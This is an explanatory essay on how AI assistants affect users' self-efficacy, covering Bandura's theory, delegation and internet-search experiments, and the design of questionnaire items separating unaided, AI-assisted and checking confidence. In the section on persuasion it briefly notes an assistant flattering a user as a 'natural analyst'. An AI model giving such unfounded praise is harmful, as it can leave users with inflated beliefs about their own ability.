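Putting in less effort is sometimes sensible. *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2018) describes a 2008 experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues in which people had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They often skipped the smallest squares, which they doubted they could hit. But among the squares they attempted, they spent more time on the smaller ones.

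Higher self-efficacy thus made people more likely to attempt a square, but led them to spend less time on it once they did. An office worker might likewise decline a task that looks impossible, work slowly through one that looks hard and rush one that looks easy.

Beck and Schmidt found that people reduced their effort mainly when time was short. On the mathematics test in their study, people under time pressure did best overall if they spent a moderate amount of time on each problem. Spending less time on a problem one can already solve leaves more for the others, but an overconfident person may spend too little.

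The relationship between self-efficacy and performance also depends on how performance is measured. In an experiment comparing different people, Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues found that higher self-efficacy reduced motivation and the quality of work on each task but increased the number of tasks people took on. A manager who counted finished tasks could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether confidence had helped from one who checked their quality.

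### "I can't" may mean "I don't want to"

In 2016, David Williams and Ryan Rhodes argued that ratings of what people "can do" also reflect what they are willing to do. In one of the National Cancer Institute's example items, people rate how certain they are that they could turn down a drink if friends offered them one that evening. Almost anyone is physically able to say no, so a low rating may mean that the person expects to want the drink.

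If self-efficacy ratings measure whether people want to do something, it is unsurprising that they predict whether people do it. Researchers could then mistake the effect of wanting to do something for the effect of believing one can do it.

Bandura's rule of writing "can" instead of "will" is meant to keep willingness out of the ratings, but it only helps if people notice the difference. Defenders of the scales also argue that self-efficacy should be related to willingness. People seldom want to commit themselves to something they think they will fail at, and according to the National Cancer Institute, self-efficacy affects behaviour partly by changing people's goals. The theory therefore predicts an overlap between the two. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a single low rating, which could come from low self-efficacy or low willingness.

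The problem should be smaller for tasks that depend mostly on skill, since Nadia can't find the faulty formula just by wanting to. It could be larger when an assistant is available. A person who has stopped writing their own reports might rate "I can write this report without AI" at 40 because they doubt their ability, or because they don't want to spend an afternoon on work the assistant would finish in a minute. Researchers could separate the two reasons by asking some users the same question with "if you had to" added. If their ratings are much higher, the original wording was also measuring reluctance.

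### Deciding what to hand to an AI

Bandura noted that people choose activities according to what they think they can manage, whether or not they are right. Someone with an AI assistant makes this kind of choice many times a day when deciding whether to do a task or hand it over. Paul, the invented user who rated himself at 80 and scored 30, would probably keep a query that he ought to hand over. A colleague who rated herself at 30 but could have scored 80 would hand it over and lose a chance to practise.

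*Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) studied such decisions in an experiment with 240 people in the United States. Participants used a person's age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it was right 77% of the time.

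Participants first rated their general ability to do the task and the AI's. They then saw twelve cases. For each, they rated from 0 to 100 how well suited they were to solve it and how well suited the AI was, and decided whether to delegate it. Nobody learned whether any answer was right. Afterwards, participants classified all twelve cases themselves, so the researchers could compare the choices with what each person would have answered alone. The team succeeded on a case if whichever of them was responsible for it got it right.

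For each case, Spitzer and Holstein took a person's rating of themselves and subtracted their general belief about themselves. They did the same for the person's ratings of the AI. These differences show whether the person felt more or less able than usual on that case, and whether the AI seemed more or less suitable than usual. The analysis did not subtract people's belief in the AI from their belief in themselves.

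| Rating for this case, compared with general belief | Effect on delegating | Effect on team success |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for oneself | −3.07 | −0.36 |
| Higher for the AI | +1.12 | +0.16 (not significant) |

These effects are for participants who received no extra information. They are in log-odds, where a positive number means that something becomes more likely and a negative number less likely. When people felt more capable than usual on a case, they were much less likely to delegate it. The team also tended to do slightly worse, but the effect on team success was only about an eighth as large.

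Spitzer and Holstein conclude that people's sense of when to delegate poorly matches what would improve the result. The difference in size alone doesn't prove this, because many delegation choices don't affect the result. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases, the AI is right on 77%, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right or both wrong on about 61% of cases, so delegating those cases wouldn't change the result. Even well-judged changes in delegation would therefore have a weakened effect on success. The negative sign is better evidence of misjudgement, since accurate feelings of being unusually capable should have improved the team's results.

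The researchers also gave some participants charts of how income varied with each characteristic, charts of how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, or both. Participants who saw only the accuracy charts followed their case-by-case ratings of themselves and of the AI more closely when deciding whether to delegate. But none of the charts significantly changed how those ratings related to team success.

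When shown no charts, participants rated the AI at 65 out of 100 in general but at 75 on average for individual cases. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism", but the label is doubtful because the higher figure is closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 77%. However, rating how "suited" an AI is to a case is not quite the same as estimating its accuracy. The gap may also come from the change of format, since the general ratings used three seven-point questions and the case ratings used a slider. But participants' ratings of themselves went through the same change and hardly moved, which is evidence against that explanation.

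A decision tree that gives one fixed answer is very different from a chatbot. Someone using a chatbot can read its work, ask for changes or delegate only part of a task, and often finds out later whether the result was any good. That feedback might correct a mistaken belief over weeks of use, but the experiment lasted about twenty minutes and gave participants no feedback.

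## How help from an AI can raise or lower belief in one's own ability

People's confidence in their ability tends to follow their past performance, but when an AI assistant has done part of the work, it is less clear what they should conclude about themselves. Suppose Nadia rates her confidence that she can find a faulty formula in a colleague's workbook at 20 out of 100, then gives the job to an assistant, which finds the formula in seconds. She might now rate herself higher because the job got done, the same because the assistant did it, or lower because the assistant made her own slowness obvious. Decades-old psychological theories bear on all three reactions.

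### Where self-efficacy comes from

In *Self-efficacy: Toward a Unifying Theory of Behavioral Change*, Bandura (1977) listed four kinds of information people use to judge what they can do: their own successes and failures, other people's performances, what others tell them, and their bodily and emotional state. Most of his evidence came from treatments for phobias, so applying the list to office work with an AI is an extrapolation.

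A person's own successes, which psychologists call mastery experience, have the most influence on self-efficacy. Repeated failures lower it, especially early on. Bandura expected people who have setbacks but notice progress to gain more confidence than people who succeed but see their improvement level off. If an assistant helps Nadia produce correct spreadsheets from the first day, she has few failures to discourage her, but also no sign that she is getting better.

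It may also be unclear which skill a learner has mastered with an AI's help. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Unravelling the relationship between self-efficacy and self-regulated strategies in GenAI-assisted writing*, suggest that polished AI suggestions can give second-language writers an experience of success, provided they can write prompts that get useful answers. Such a learner may become more confident about prompting than about writing. Xue and Chen describe research on AI's effect on writing self-efficacy as inconsistent.

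Watching others has a weaker effect, because the observer has to infer "if they can do it, so can I". In the studies Bandura reviewed, people with phobias benefited more from watching someone struggle and succeed than from watching an effortless expert. It also helped if that person resembled them. An AI that produces a finished formula in seconds shows no struggle and doesn't resemble Nadia, so watching it should do little for her unaided self-efficacy. Watching a colleague of similar ability complete the task with the assistant might do more, but mainly for her with-AI self-efficacy.

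Persuasion alone is also weak, because a failure can quickly undo it. Bandura warned that if persuaders raise people's expectations without helping them succeed, those people will probably fail, which discredits the persuaders and lowers self-efficacy further. An assistant that tells Nadia she is a natural analyst takes this risk. But if she always has the assistant open, the failure that would correct her belief may not come for months, so a belief based on unfounded praise could last longer than Bandura expected. His evidence on persuasion was fairly thin. In many of the studies, researchers told patients that a treatment would work, not that the patients were capable, and often didn't measure what the patients came to believe.

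Finally, people tend to read tension as a sign that they will do badly, so an assistant that makes a task less stressful should raise self-efficacy. Han, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Academic Writing Experience and University Students' Academic Self-Efficacy*, surveyed 1,128 students in eastern China who had used AI for academic writing. Students who reported better experiences also had higher academic self-efficacy. In the statistical model, positive emotions such as enjoyment and pride accounted for about 64% of this association.

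That figure is weak evidence that good feelings raised the students' confidence. They answered all the questions at one time, and the scales for positive emotion and self-efficacy correlated at 0.94 after an adjustment for measurement error. Cheerful students may have rated everything highly. The survey also had no comparison group of students who didn't use AI.

Even if the assistant calms Nadia, she may stay calm only while it is available. Bandura noted that people can act boldly where they have safeguards and keep all their doubts about situations without safeguards. In that case, her with-AI self-efficacy would rise while her unaided self-efficacy stayed the same.

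### When people credit the help

According to Bandura, a success is more likely to strengthen self-efficacy when it is "perceived as resulting from skill than from fortuitous or special external aids". He added that the more extensive the aids, the more likely people are to credit them for the success. An assistant that writes a whole analysis is an extensive aid, so Nadia's success with it should do little to strengthen her belief that she could write one alone.

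The passage makes a comparison, so success with help could still have some effect. It also concerns the cause people perceive, which may not be the real one. Bandura was worried here about patients who had become more capable but mistakenly credited their circumstances. AI users could make the same mistake. Someone who chose the method, rejected two bad drafts and noticed a missing column might still say that the software did everything.

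On the same page, Bandura wrote that people take success with little effort as a sign of ability, which strengthens self-efficacy, but that success at an easy task gives them no new information. Work with an AI often takes little effort. If Nadia overlooks how much the assistant contributed, she may take the lack of effort as a sign of talent. If she notices, she may conclude only that the assistant made the task easy. We therefore can't make a firm prediction from the theory until we know how she explains the result. An evaluator could ask her how much of the result she credits to her own skill.

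How a user explains a failure also matters. If the assistant gives Nadia a wrong total and she blames the assistant, her unaided self-efficacy should hardly fall. If she thinks a competent analyst would have caught the error, her unaided self-efficacy may fall more, and her checking self-efficacy may fall too.

### Help that ends with practice alone

Bandura held that people can become convinced of their own competence even when they receive obvious help, whereas some psychologists had concluded that they must work unaided or with help they barely notice. His preferred treatment for phobias, participant modelling, gave patients a great deal of obvious help. The therapist first demonstrated the feared activity and then did it with the patient, starting with easy steps and short periods and using protective equipment or a milder version of the threat. As patients improved, the therapist withdrew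 these aids until they could cope alone. Patients then practised without the therapist's direction.

Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos (1975), in *Generalizing change through participant modeling with self-directed mastery*, tested whether practising alone after guided treatment makes a difference. All the patients were adults with phobias who received participant modelling. One group received nothing more, while the others then practised alone with either a familiar threat or varied threats. Those who practised alone were less afraid and felt more competent afterwards than those who had only the guided treatment. They were also less afraid of things the treatment had not covered.

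This is good evidence that self-efficacy can rise even with heavy assistance. It is weaker evidence that practising alone mattered in itself, because the patients who did so also got extra practice. Bandura later listed more exposure to the threat and the chance to improve one's skills among the benefits of independent practice.

In 1977, he wrote that success in more varied circumstances is more likely to confirm people's self-efficacy. But in the 1975 experiment, practising with the familiar threat reduced fear more thoroughly and produced a stronger sense of competence than practising with varied threats. Variety might still help later, once people have had enough success with the familiar version.

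Nadia could do the equivalent by watching the assistant trace a faulty formula, tracing the next few herself with hints, and then closing the assistant and doing several more alone. The comparison is imperfect because a phobic patient often needs to discover that a threat is harmless, while Nadia needs to learn a technique. But in both cases, it is hard to credit the help for a success that comes after the help has ended. Ordinary use of an assistant doesn't include this unaided stage unless the user, a teacher or the tool's designer adds it.

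### Getting others to act for you

Many people who use an assistant don't plan to do the task alone later. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, Bandura (2017) distinguishes acting individually, acting collectively and acting through a proxy. Proxy agency means getting someone else to secure a result for you, as when a shop owner hires an accountant. *The convergence paradox*, a 2026 article about generative AI, treats reliance on such systems as a clear case of proxy agency.

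Using a proxy is often sensible, because nobody has time to master everything. But Bandura wrote in 1982 about the "self-debilitating effects of proxy control". People who rely on a proxy get fewer mastery experiences, so their skills may not develop and their belief in themselves may weaken, even as they grow more confident in the proxy. This process differs from crediting the help for a success. Nadia could correctly judge how much the assistant contributed to each success and still lose confidence over a year, because she had no recent successes of her own to remember.

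Much of the evidence comes from exercise classes, where the instructor is the proxy. *The Dilemma of Proxy-Agency in Exercise*, a doctoral thesis by Shields, compared people who preferred a lot of instructor contact with people who preferred little. The high-contact group was less confident about exercising and about coping if the class were suddenly cancelled. People who relied more on the instructor also tended to have lower self-efficacy and more confidence in the instructor.

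A second study in the thesis looked at what people chose to do when they faced losing the class. Those who preferred high contact were less likely to choose an activity they would manage themselves. They also felt less confident about their alternative and expected it to be harder.

These comparisons don't show that relying on an instructor lowered anyone's self-efficacy. The high-contact group had less experience exercising on their own, so some may have chosen an instructor because they already doubted themselves. The same problem would affect a survey that found low confidence among heavy AI users.

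Research on cardiac rehabilitation, in which staff help people exercise safely after heart trouble, is more mixed. *Too much of a good thing?* starts from the concern that patients who depend heavily on staff may struggle once they manage their own exercise. But in a study by Bray, Saville and Brawley, patients who imagined a supportive helper reported more confidence in both the helper and themselves than those who imagined a neutral one. *Proxy Efficacy*, which followed 29 patients through a 12-week programme, found that patients' early confidence in staff, together with their attendance, predicted their own self-efficacy for exercise seven weeks later.

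The patients in these programmes still did the exercise themselves, which may explain why trust in a helper could go along with self-efficacy. An accountant or an AI, by contrast, can do the entire task. Proxy agency therefore seems most likely to weaken self-efficacy when it replaces practice, and a high rating of an assistant's ability is not by itself a warning sign.

### When people credit themselves

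Experiments on internet search suggest that people sometimes don't notice the help they receive, though the theories discussed so far assume they do. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine such experiments in 2015. In the basic design, some people searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as why golf balls have dimples, and others worked without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as how tornadoes form. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

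The unrelated questions matter because someone who has just read about golf balls knows more about them, so a higher rating for that subject could be accurate. Reading about golf balls teaches nothing about tornadoes, so it wouldn't justify a higher rating there. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people had confused what they could look up with what they knew.

Further experiments tested other explanations. The difference remained when both groups spent the same time on the same content. It also appeared when people's searches turned up no useful answer, so it could not depend on what they had read. To test whether people had assumed they could use the internet for the second set of questions too, the researchers asked them how active their brains would be while they answered. Those who had searched expected more activity, which suggests they were not counting on the internet.

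Some of the eight related studies Adrian Ward published in 2021 measured cognitive self-esteem, which *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search Tools* (2025) defines as people's view of their own ability to think, remember and locate information. People who had answered trivia questions with Google scored higher on this measure. It is broad and includes finding information, so a higher score is not the same as higher self-efficacy for a specific task.

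*We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) describes another of Ward's results, in which people who had used Google predicted that they would do better on a second test without it, but did no better. Their prediction is essentially a rating of unaided self-efficacy. Making people write down their own answer before searching reduced the inflated confidence, presumably because it showed them what they hadn't known.

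Ward also had participants look up answers with either Google or Wikipedia. Participants later saw 70 questions, 50 familiar and 20 new, and said whether they had answered each one from their own knowledge or from the internet. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, Google users were less accurate and more often credited their own memory. A Wikipedia user has to open an article and look through it, which probably makes the outside source easier to remember.

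### How well the search findings hold up

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments of Knowledge*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. Their report is a conference abstract with no figures, so it is unclear whether the effect was absent or the study had too few participants to detect it.

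Stephanie Pieschl's 2021 experiment with 184 people more specifically challenges Fisher's argument that people mistake the internet's knowledge for their own. People who used the internet overestimated how well they would answer the questions at hand. This did not carry over to a later, unrelated set of questions, and such carry-over was central to Fisher's argument.

*An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022) then repeated the part of the experiment that had shown an effect. In this study, 166 people each wrote one explanation with the internet and one without. They rated their confidence in giving a good answer from 1 to 7, and two raters scored the answers from 0 to 7. Participants' confidence before writing exceeded their scores by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it.

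The difference is small, and it reached the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. The ratings also concerned answers that people would write with the internet open, so they are closer to with-AI self-efficacy than to belief about what one knows unaided. Participants judged themselves more accurately when they were shown beforehand how the raters would score their answers, so some of the overconfidence probably came from not knowing what a good answer required.

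The results may conflict partly because people searched in different ways. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation with nine experiments, concludes that the effect depends on the cues available during the search. Speed seems to be one of these cues, since Hamilton and Qi found in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* that getting answers instantly raised people's confidence in their own knowledge.

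Chatbots are fast, which should make it easier for users to take credit for the chatbot's answers. Fisher gives a related explanation in *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (Rutsch, 2015): people who search online don't have to face their ignorance and ask someone for help. A chatbot user does ask for help and gets a conversational reply, which might make the source of the answer more obvious than it is with a search box. The search experiments can't show whether this effect is stronger than the effect of speed.

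### When to expect a rise, a fall or no change

The table applies these explanations to unaided self-efficacy. The predictions for AI are partly extrapolation, especially those for a fall.

| Explanation | Rise | Fall | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge themselves by what they think caused the result | The user credits their own skill, for example after succeeding with the AI closed | The user fails and blames their own ability | The user credits the AI |
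| Relying on a proxy replaces practice | The AI supports the user while they do the task themselves | The user hands over the task for months and stops practising | The user delegates some tasks but still practises on similar ones |
| People mistake the tool's knowledge for their own | Answers come quickly and the user never tests what they know | The user tries first, and the AI's answer exposes an unexpected gap | The user remembers clearly which parts came from the AI |

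Bandura's account of credit is compatible with the search experiments. Bandura predicts that people's belief in their own ability will rise little if they recognise the help, and the experiments suggest that they can fail to recognise it. If Nadia's rating rises after a month with an assistant, how she explains her successes can help show why.

The effects should also appear at different speeds. People in the search experiments became more confident within a single session, but losing confidence through lack of practice would probably take weeks or months. So a one-afternoon study could find that an assistant raises unaided self-efficacy even if a year of using it would lower it.

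## Writing items for work with AI, without AI and for checking AI

To measure whether an assistant has changed people's unaided self-efficacy, an evaluator needs items that everyone will read as being about unaided work. "I can write this report" becomes ambiguous when people have an assistant, because one person may rate how well they could write the report alone while another rates how sure they are of finishing it with the assistant's help.

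Suppose Nadia rates the statement at 40 before her company buys an assistant and at 90 a month later. She may have become a better writer, or she may now be counting the assistant as part of what she can do. The second rating would be honest in either case, but only in the first would we expect her to write better than before when the assistant is down. Fisher and his colleagues needed an extra experiment to deal with a similar ambiguity in their internet search studies. It is simpler to state in every item what help is available.

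### A scale that varies the help

In *Computer Self-Efficacy*, Compeau and Higgins (1995) used a survey of Canadian managers and professionals to develop a scale that is a good model for these items. It became the most widely used measure of people's confidence with computers. Respondents imagine doing their job with an unfamiliar software package. The job and the package stay the same in all ten items, and only the circumstances change, mainly the help available. In one item there is "no one around to tell me what to do", and in another "I could call someone for help if I got stuck".

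For each item, people answer "no" or "yes". After a "yes", they rate their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 10 ("totally confident"), as labelled in Universität Duisburg-Essen's *Computer Self-Efficacy Measure*. The number of "yes" answers measures level, and the ratings measure strength. Downey and Bartczak (2008) explain in *Using Levels of Difficulty to Judge Computer Ability* that the amount of help takes the place of task difficulty, because the same job is harder with less help.

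Researchers also have to decide how to score a "no". Downey and Bartczak averaged only the ratings that followed a "yes". With that method, someone who says "yes" to only three of ten items and rates each at 9 would score 9, higher than someone who says "yes" to all ten and rates each at 7. Counting every "no" as 0 gives scores of 2.7 and 7, which seems to describe the two people much better.

A single average also hides the difference between confidence in working alone and confidence in working with a helper. Thatcher, Gundlach and colleagues (2007), in *Individual and Human-Assisted Computer Self Efficacy*, used a ten-item scale with three items about managing without a helper and three about getting help from another person. The other four concerned things like extra time or the software's built-in help. The researchers gave the scale to 153 students on an introductory computing course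 and 149 on a more advanced one. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only 0.53 in one group and 0.38 in the other.

The two subscores also related differently to how easy students found the technology to use. After allowing for the other predictors, the standardised coefficients were 0.35 and 0.39 for confidence in working alone, and 0.03 and 0.00 for confidence with a helper. This difference partly follows from the wording, since "easy to use" normally means easy to use by oneself. Thatcher and colleagues also did not test how well anyone performed. But the results show that people can answer the two kinds of item differently, and that averaging them loses information.

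### Where the old scale falls short

Even a scale designed to vary the help available can leave people unsure what help they would have. In one item, the person has "never used a package like it before". Downey and Bartczak suspected that some people assumed they could still ask for help and others assumed they couldn't. They also noted that the scale has no items with a lot of help. At most, another person demonstrates the software, helps the user get started or answers a call. No item describes someone doing the whole job, as an AI assistant may.

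Compeau and Higgins's scale doesn't specify the job either. Downey and Bartczak gave four self-efficacy scales, including this one, to 308 trainee officers in the US Navy, 99 of whom also took a spreadsheet test. When they compared the scales in one model, a scale listing particular spreadsheet tasks strongly predicted the test score, and Compeau and Higgins's scale didn't significantly improve the prediction.

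Downey and Bartczak went further, concluding that computing scales often don't need graded difficulty. Two general statements about computer ability predicted anxiety about computers and liking for them better than the longer scales did. This is a fair reason to keep attitude surveys short. But evaluators of AI assistants mostly want to know about particular tasks, and the general statements didn't improve the prediction of spreadsheet test results once the task-specific scale was in the model.

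Compeau herself has argued for replacing the scale. Correia, Compeau and Thatcher (2016), in *Implications of Technological Progress for the Measurement of Technology Acceptance Variables*, point out that it comes from research between 1989 and 1991, when dealing with unfamiliar software was central to using a computer. Torres, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *Computer Self Efficacy*, repeated the original study with business students and found support for 9 hypotheses, down from 16 in 1995. The 2016 paper's replacement has 15 items, rated from 0 to 100, on activities from buying a technology to fixing it. It no longer varies the help available to the user, which is the part of the original most worth keeping for AI assistants.

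An early trial of an AI tool shows what can go wrong. In *Evaluation of a Recommender System for Assisting Novice Game Designers* (2019), Machado, Gopstein and colleagues asked 87 students to recreate Space Invaders. Of the games made with an AI recommender that suggested game elements, 30 of 45 earned full marks, compared with 20 of 42 made without it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in computer self-efficacy. The researchers credit their scale to a 1998 paper by George Marakas and two colleagues, though the one question they describe closely matches Compeau and Higgins's item about never having used a similar package. The AI group gave higher ratings on that question, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing several questions.

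This is weak evidence that the recommender left confidence unchanged. Machado and colleagues compared the groups question by question, and an average over all the questions might have revealed a small but consistent difference. More importantly, the ratings concerned the version of the software each group had used, so the AI group reported its self-efficacy with AI and the other group reported its self-efficacy without AI. Even a large difference would not have shown how the recommender affected anyone's confidence in designing a game alone.

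### Current AI self-efficacy scales

Researchers have since written scales specifically for AI. Correia and colleagues distinguish between using a technology as the goal itself and using it to complete some other task, which helps sort these scales. Someone may be certain they can operate an assistant but doubt that it will help them produce a good report. Both beliefs differ from confidence in writing the report without it.

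In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues (2026) tested a five-item scale called AILRSE-5 with 20,173 survey responses from 12 countries. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that they are confident in their ability to do things such as "learn how to use new AI technologies independently". Here "independently" means learning about AI without help, so a person who can't write a paragraph without ChatGPT could truthfully give this item the top rating.

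Other scales cover students. Gu, He and Zhang (2026), in *The relationship between college students' AI technology dependence and learning burnout*, gave 466 Chinese undergraduates a 22-item scale about assistance from AI, human-like interaction with it, comfort with it and technological skills. Yao and Fan, in *Self-efficacy in AI-assisted L2 academic writing*, developed a scale for people who use AI to write academic texts in a second language. Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Validating student AI competency self-efficacy (SAICS) scale and its framework*, developed one for school pupils who use AI in their learning.

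| Scale | Operating AI or learning to | Achieving a result with AI | Working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILRSE-5 | Understanding AI, learning to use it, learning to use it independently | Learning to apply AI in daily life or to solve a problem | None |
| 22-item scale used by Gu and colleagues | Technological skills | Completing learning tasks with AI | None |
| Scale by Yao and Fan | Working with AI during writing | Academic writing with AI | None |
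| Scale by Chiu and colleagues | Using AI safely and ethically | Using AI productively in learning | None |

The scales serve other purposes, so the empty last column is not a fault in them. A government that wants to know who will struggle to learn about AI has good reason to use AILRSE-5. But an evaluator might mistake a high score for a sign of general capability. In the surveys by Oksanen and colleagues, a positive attitude towards AI was the best predictor of a high score in all 12 countries. Finnish workers surveyed twice also tended to score slightly higher when they were using AI text generators at least weekly. A similar rise after a company introduced an assistant would suggest that staff felt readier to use AI, but it would not show whether they felt able to do their work without it.

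Confidence in working without AI is easily confused with confidence in using it. Gu and colleagues argue that students who let AI replace their own thinking lose confidence in solving problems independently, and that this lowers their AI self-efficacy. But a student who has lost confidence in writing essays alone might have become more confident about getting one from an AI. Testing the argument would require a separate measure of unaided self-efficacy.

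### Two results that depend on the wording

In *From Voice to Value*, Perera, Szabó and colleagues (2024) studied an app for dictating restaurant reviews. Fourteen people tried two versions, aiming to write at least five reviews with each. One version only transcribed their speech. The other also used GPT-4 to tidy the text, revise it on request and suggest improvements. After each version, participants rated from 0 to 10 how certain they were that they could use the app to give a good review. At the end, they rated their confidence without such a tool and with the app in general.

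| Situation | Average rating (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Without the app | 4.86 |
| Voice-only version | 8.25 |
| Version with GPT-4 | 9.00 |
| App in general | 9.14 |

Perera and colleagues concluded that the GPT-4 version had increased people's self-efficacy in their review-writing abilities. The ratings don't show this, because nobody rated their unaided ability before using the app. The gap between 4.86 and 9.14 compares unaided with assisted self-efficacy at the end of the study. It would be just as large whether unaided self-efficacy had risen from 3 to 4.86 or fallen from 7 to 4.86.

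It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to GPT-4. The highest rating was for dictating reviews to an app, with or without a language model, and the voice-only version had already reached 8.25, so much of the extra confidence may have come from not having to type. Having people rate their confidence with and without the app in the same questionnaire could also have exaggerated the difference.

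Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) noticed the ambiguity in their own pilot study of student writing, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*. They had 13 Korean undergraduates write two short argumentative essays each. Students used ChatGPT for ideas, for writing the text, for both or not at all, and rated their self-efficacy from 0 to 100 after each essay.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Average self-efficacy |
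|---|---|---|
| Ideas and text | 4 | 82.2 |
| Ideas only | 2 | 80.1 |
| Text only | 5 | 76.6 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 |

Many of the items began with "I was able to" and named a skill such as using evidence effectively. A student might agree because ChatGPT had found the evidence. One item was about resolving difficulties "independently", but it was unclear whether asking ChatGPT counted. The past tense is also a problem because it may lead students to report on the essay they just finished instead of judging what they can do now.

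Some students with full AI help felt the text was disconnected from their own voice. Song and colleagues suspect that full help "may build self-efficacy with AI rather than for independent writing". That seems plausible, but their items can't test it. To do that, all four groups would need to rate the same statement, such as "I can write another essay like this without AI".

The groups were also far too small for firm conclusions. Judging by the average and standard deviation, one of the two students without AI scored about 45 and the other about 79. The higher score is close to the average with full help, so the 20-point gap is largely due to the lower scorer, who was used to writing with AI. In the group that used ChatGPT only for the text, all five students' ratings fell from the first essay to the second, by 5.7 points on average. Song and colleagues think the students may have compared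 their own drafts unfavourably with the AI's version. If so, their unaided self-efficacy probably fell, but the wording leaves open whether they also lost confidence in writing with ChatGPT.

### Twelve items for one analysis

The items below name tasks of increasing difficulty, as Bandura recommends, and vary the help available, an idea from Compeau and Higgins. They use the shop's workbook from the earlier spreadsheet scale, and the job is always to rank ten products by profit. The introduction could read: "This workbook holds 2,000 rows of a shop's sales. You have a spreadsheet program and its help pages, and you can't ask another person. How certain are you that you can do each of the following right now?" The last column shows Nadia's ratings.

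| Condition | Item | Rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1. Without AI, rank the products correctly when every sale is listed with its cost | 90 |
| | 2. Without AI, rank the products correctly when the costs are on a second sheet | 60 |
| | 3. Without AI, rank the products correctly when the costs are on a second sheet and product names are spelled in several ways | 40 |
| | 4. Without AI, rank the products correctly when the costs are on a second sheet, spellings vary and some sales appear twice | 10 |
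| With AI | 5. With the assistant available, rank the products correctly when every sale is listed with its cost | 100 |
| | 6. With the assistant available, rank the products correctly when the costs are on a second sheet | 90 |
| | 7. With the assistant available, rank the products correctly when the costs are on a second sheet and product names are spelled in several ways | 80 |
| | 8. With the assistant available, rank the products correctly when the costs are on a second sheet, spellings vary and some sales appear twice | 50 |
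| Checking | 9. Without AI, find any mistake in the assistant's ranking when every sale is listed with its cost | 80 |
| | 10. Without AI, find any mistake in the assistant's ranking when the costs are on a second sheet | 50 |
| | 11. Without AI, find any mistake in the assistant's ranking when the costs are on a second sheet and product names are spelled in several ways | 20 |
| | 12. Without AI, find any mistake in the assistant's ranking when the costs are on a second sheet, spellings vary and some sales appear twice | 10 |

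Nadia's average confidence ratings are 50 for working without AI, 80 for working with AI and 40 for checking AI output. An evaluator should keep these subscores separate, because the average of all twelve ratings, about 57, doesn't describe her confidence in any real situation.

The form also has to explain what "without AI" means. Many spreadsheet programs and search engines now have AI built in, so people may still be using AI after they close the chatbot. Here, the unaided and checking items rule out web search and the spreadsheet's AI features but allow its ordinary help pages. For the with-AI items, the form should give the assistant's name and version and state that the assistant can open the workbook. Otherwise, one person may imagine a free chatbot that can only read pasted text, while another imagines an agent that does the entire analysis.

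Time limits matter too, particularly for checking. If Nadia had an hour to rank the products and another hour to check the assistant's ranking, she could check it by redoing the whole job. If she had an hour for ranking but only fifteen minutes for checking, the checking items would measure whether she can find a mistake without redoing the work, which is more useful to know. Any later test should use the same limits and kinds of workbook.

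The items for each condition should appear together, under a reminder of what help is allowed. Half the respondents could answer the unaided items first and the other half the AI-assisted items first, so that the evaluator can see whether the order affects the ratings.

### Reading the differences

| Comparison | Nadia's scores | Meaning of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| With AI minus unaided | 80 − 50 = 30 | Confidence that depends on having the assistant |
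| With AI minus checking | 80 − 40 = 40 | Confidence in getting a correct result beyond confidence in finding mistakes in the AI's work |
| Unaided minus checking | 50 − 40 = 10 | How much harder a quick check seems than doing the job |

The 30-point difference between with-AI and unaided self-efficacy is the same kind of gap that Perera and colleagues found. It doesn't measure a gain from using the assistant, since Nadia could have given the same ratings before she opened it, based only on what she had heard. A large gap isn't necessarily bad, because a good tool should make people more confident that the job will get done. It becomes a concern if she may have to work without the tool, or if her job is supposed to teach her the skill.

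Ratings with AI should rarely be lower than ratings without it. Nadia can still do any part of the job herself, so having the assistant shouldn't make a correct ranking less likely. If she rates herself lower with AI, she may have misread the items, or she may expect the assistant to mislead her or waste her time. A short follow-up question would help to find out which.

The 40-point difference between Nadia's average with-AI and checking self-efficacy shows how much she is relying on the assistant to be right. That can be reasonable if the assistant rarely makes mistakes with this kind of workbook, or if a colleague checks the result. Her reliance is greatest for the workbook with varied spellings, where she rates herself at 80 for getting a correct ranking but only 20 for finding a mistake in the assistant's. If the assistant treats two spellings as separate products, she expects to miss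 it. An evaluator might give her practice finding that kind of error, or have the assistant list the names it has merged.

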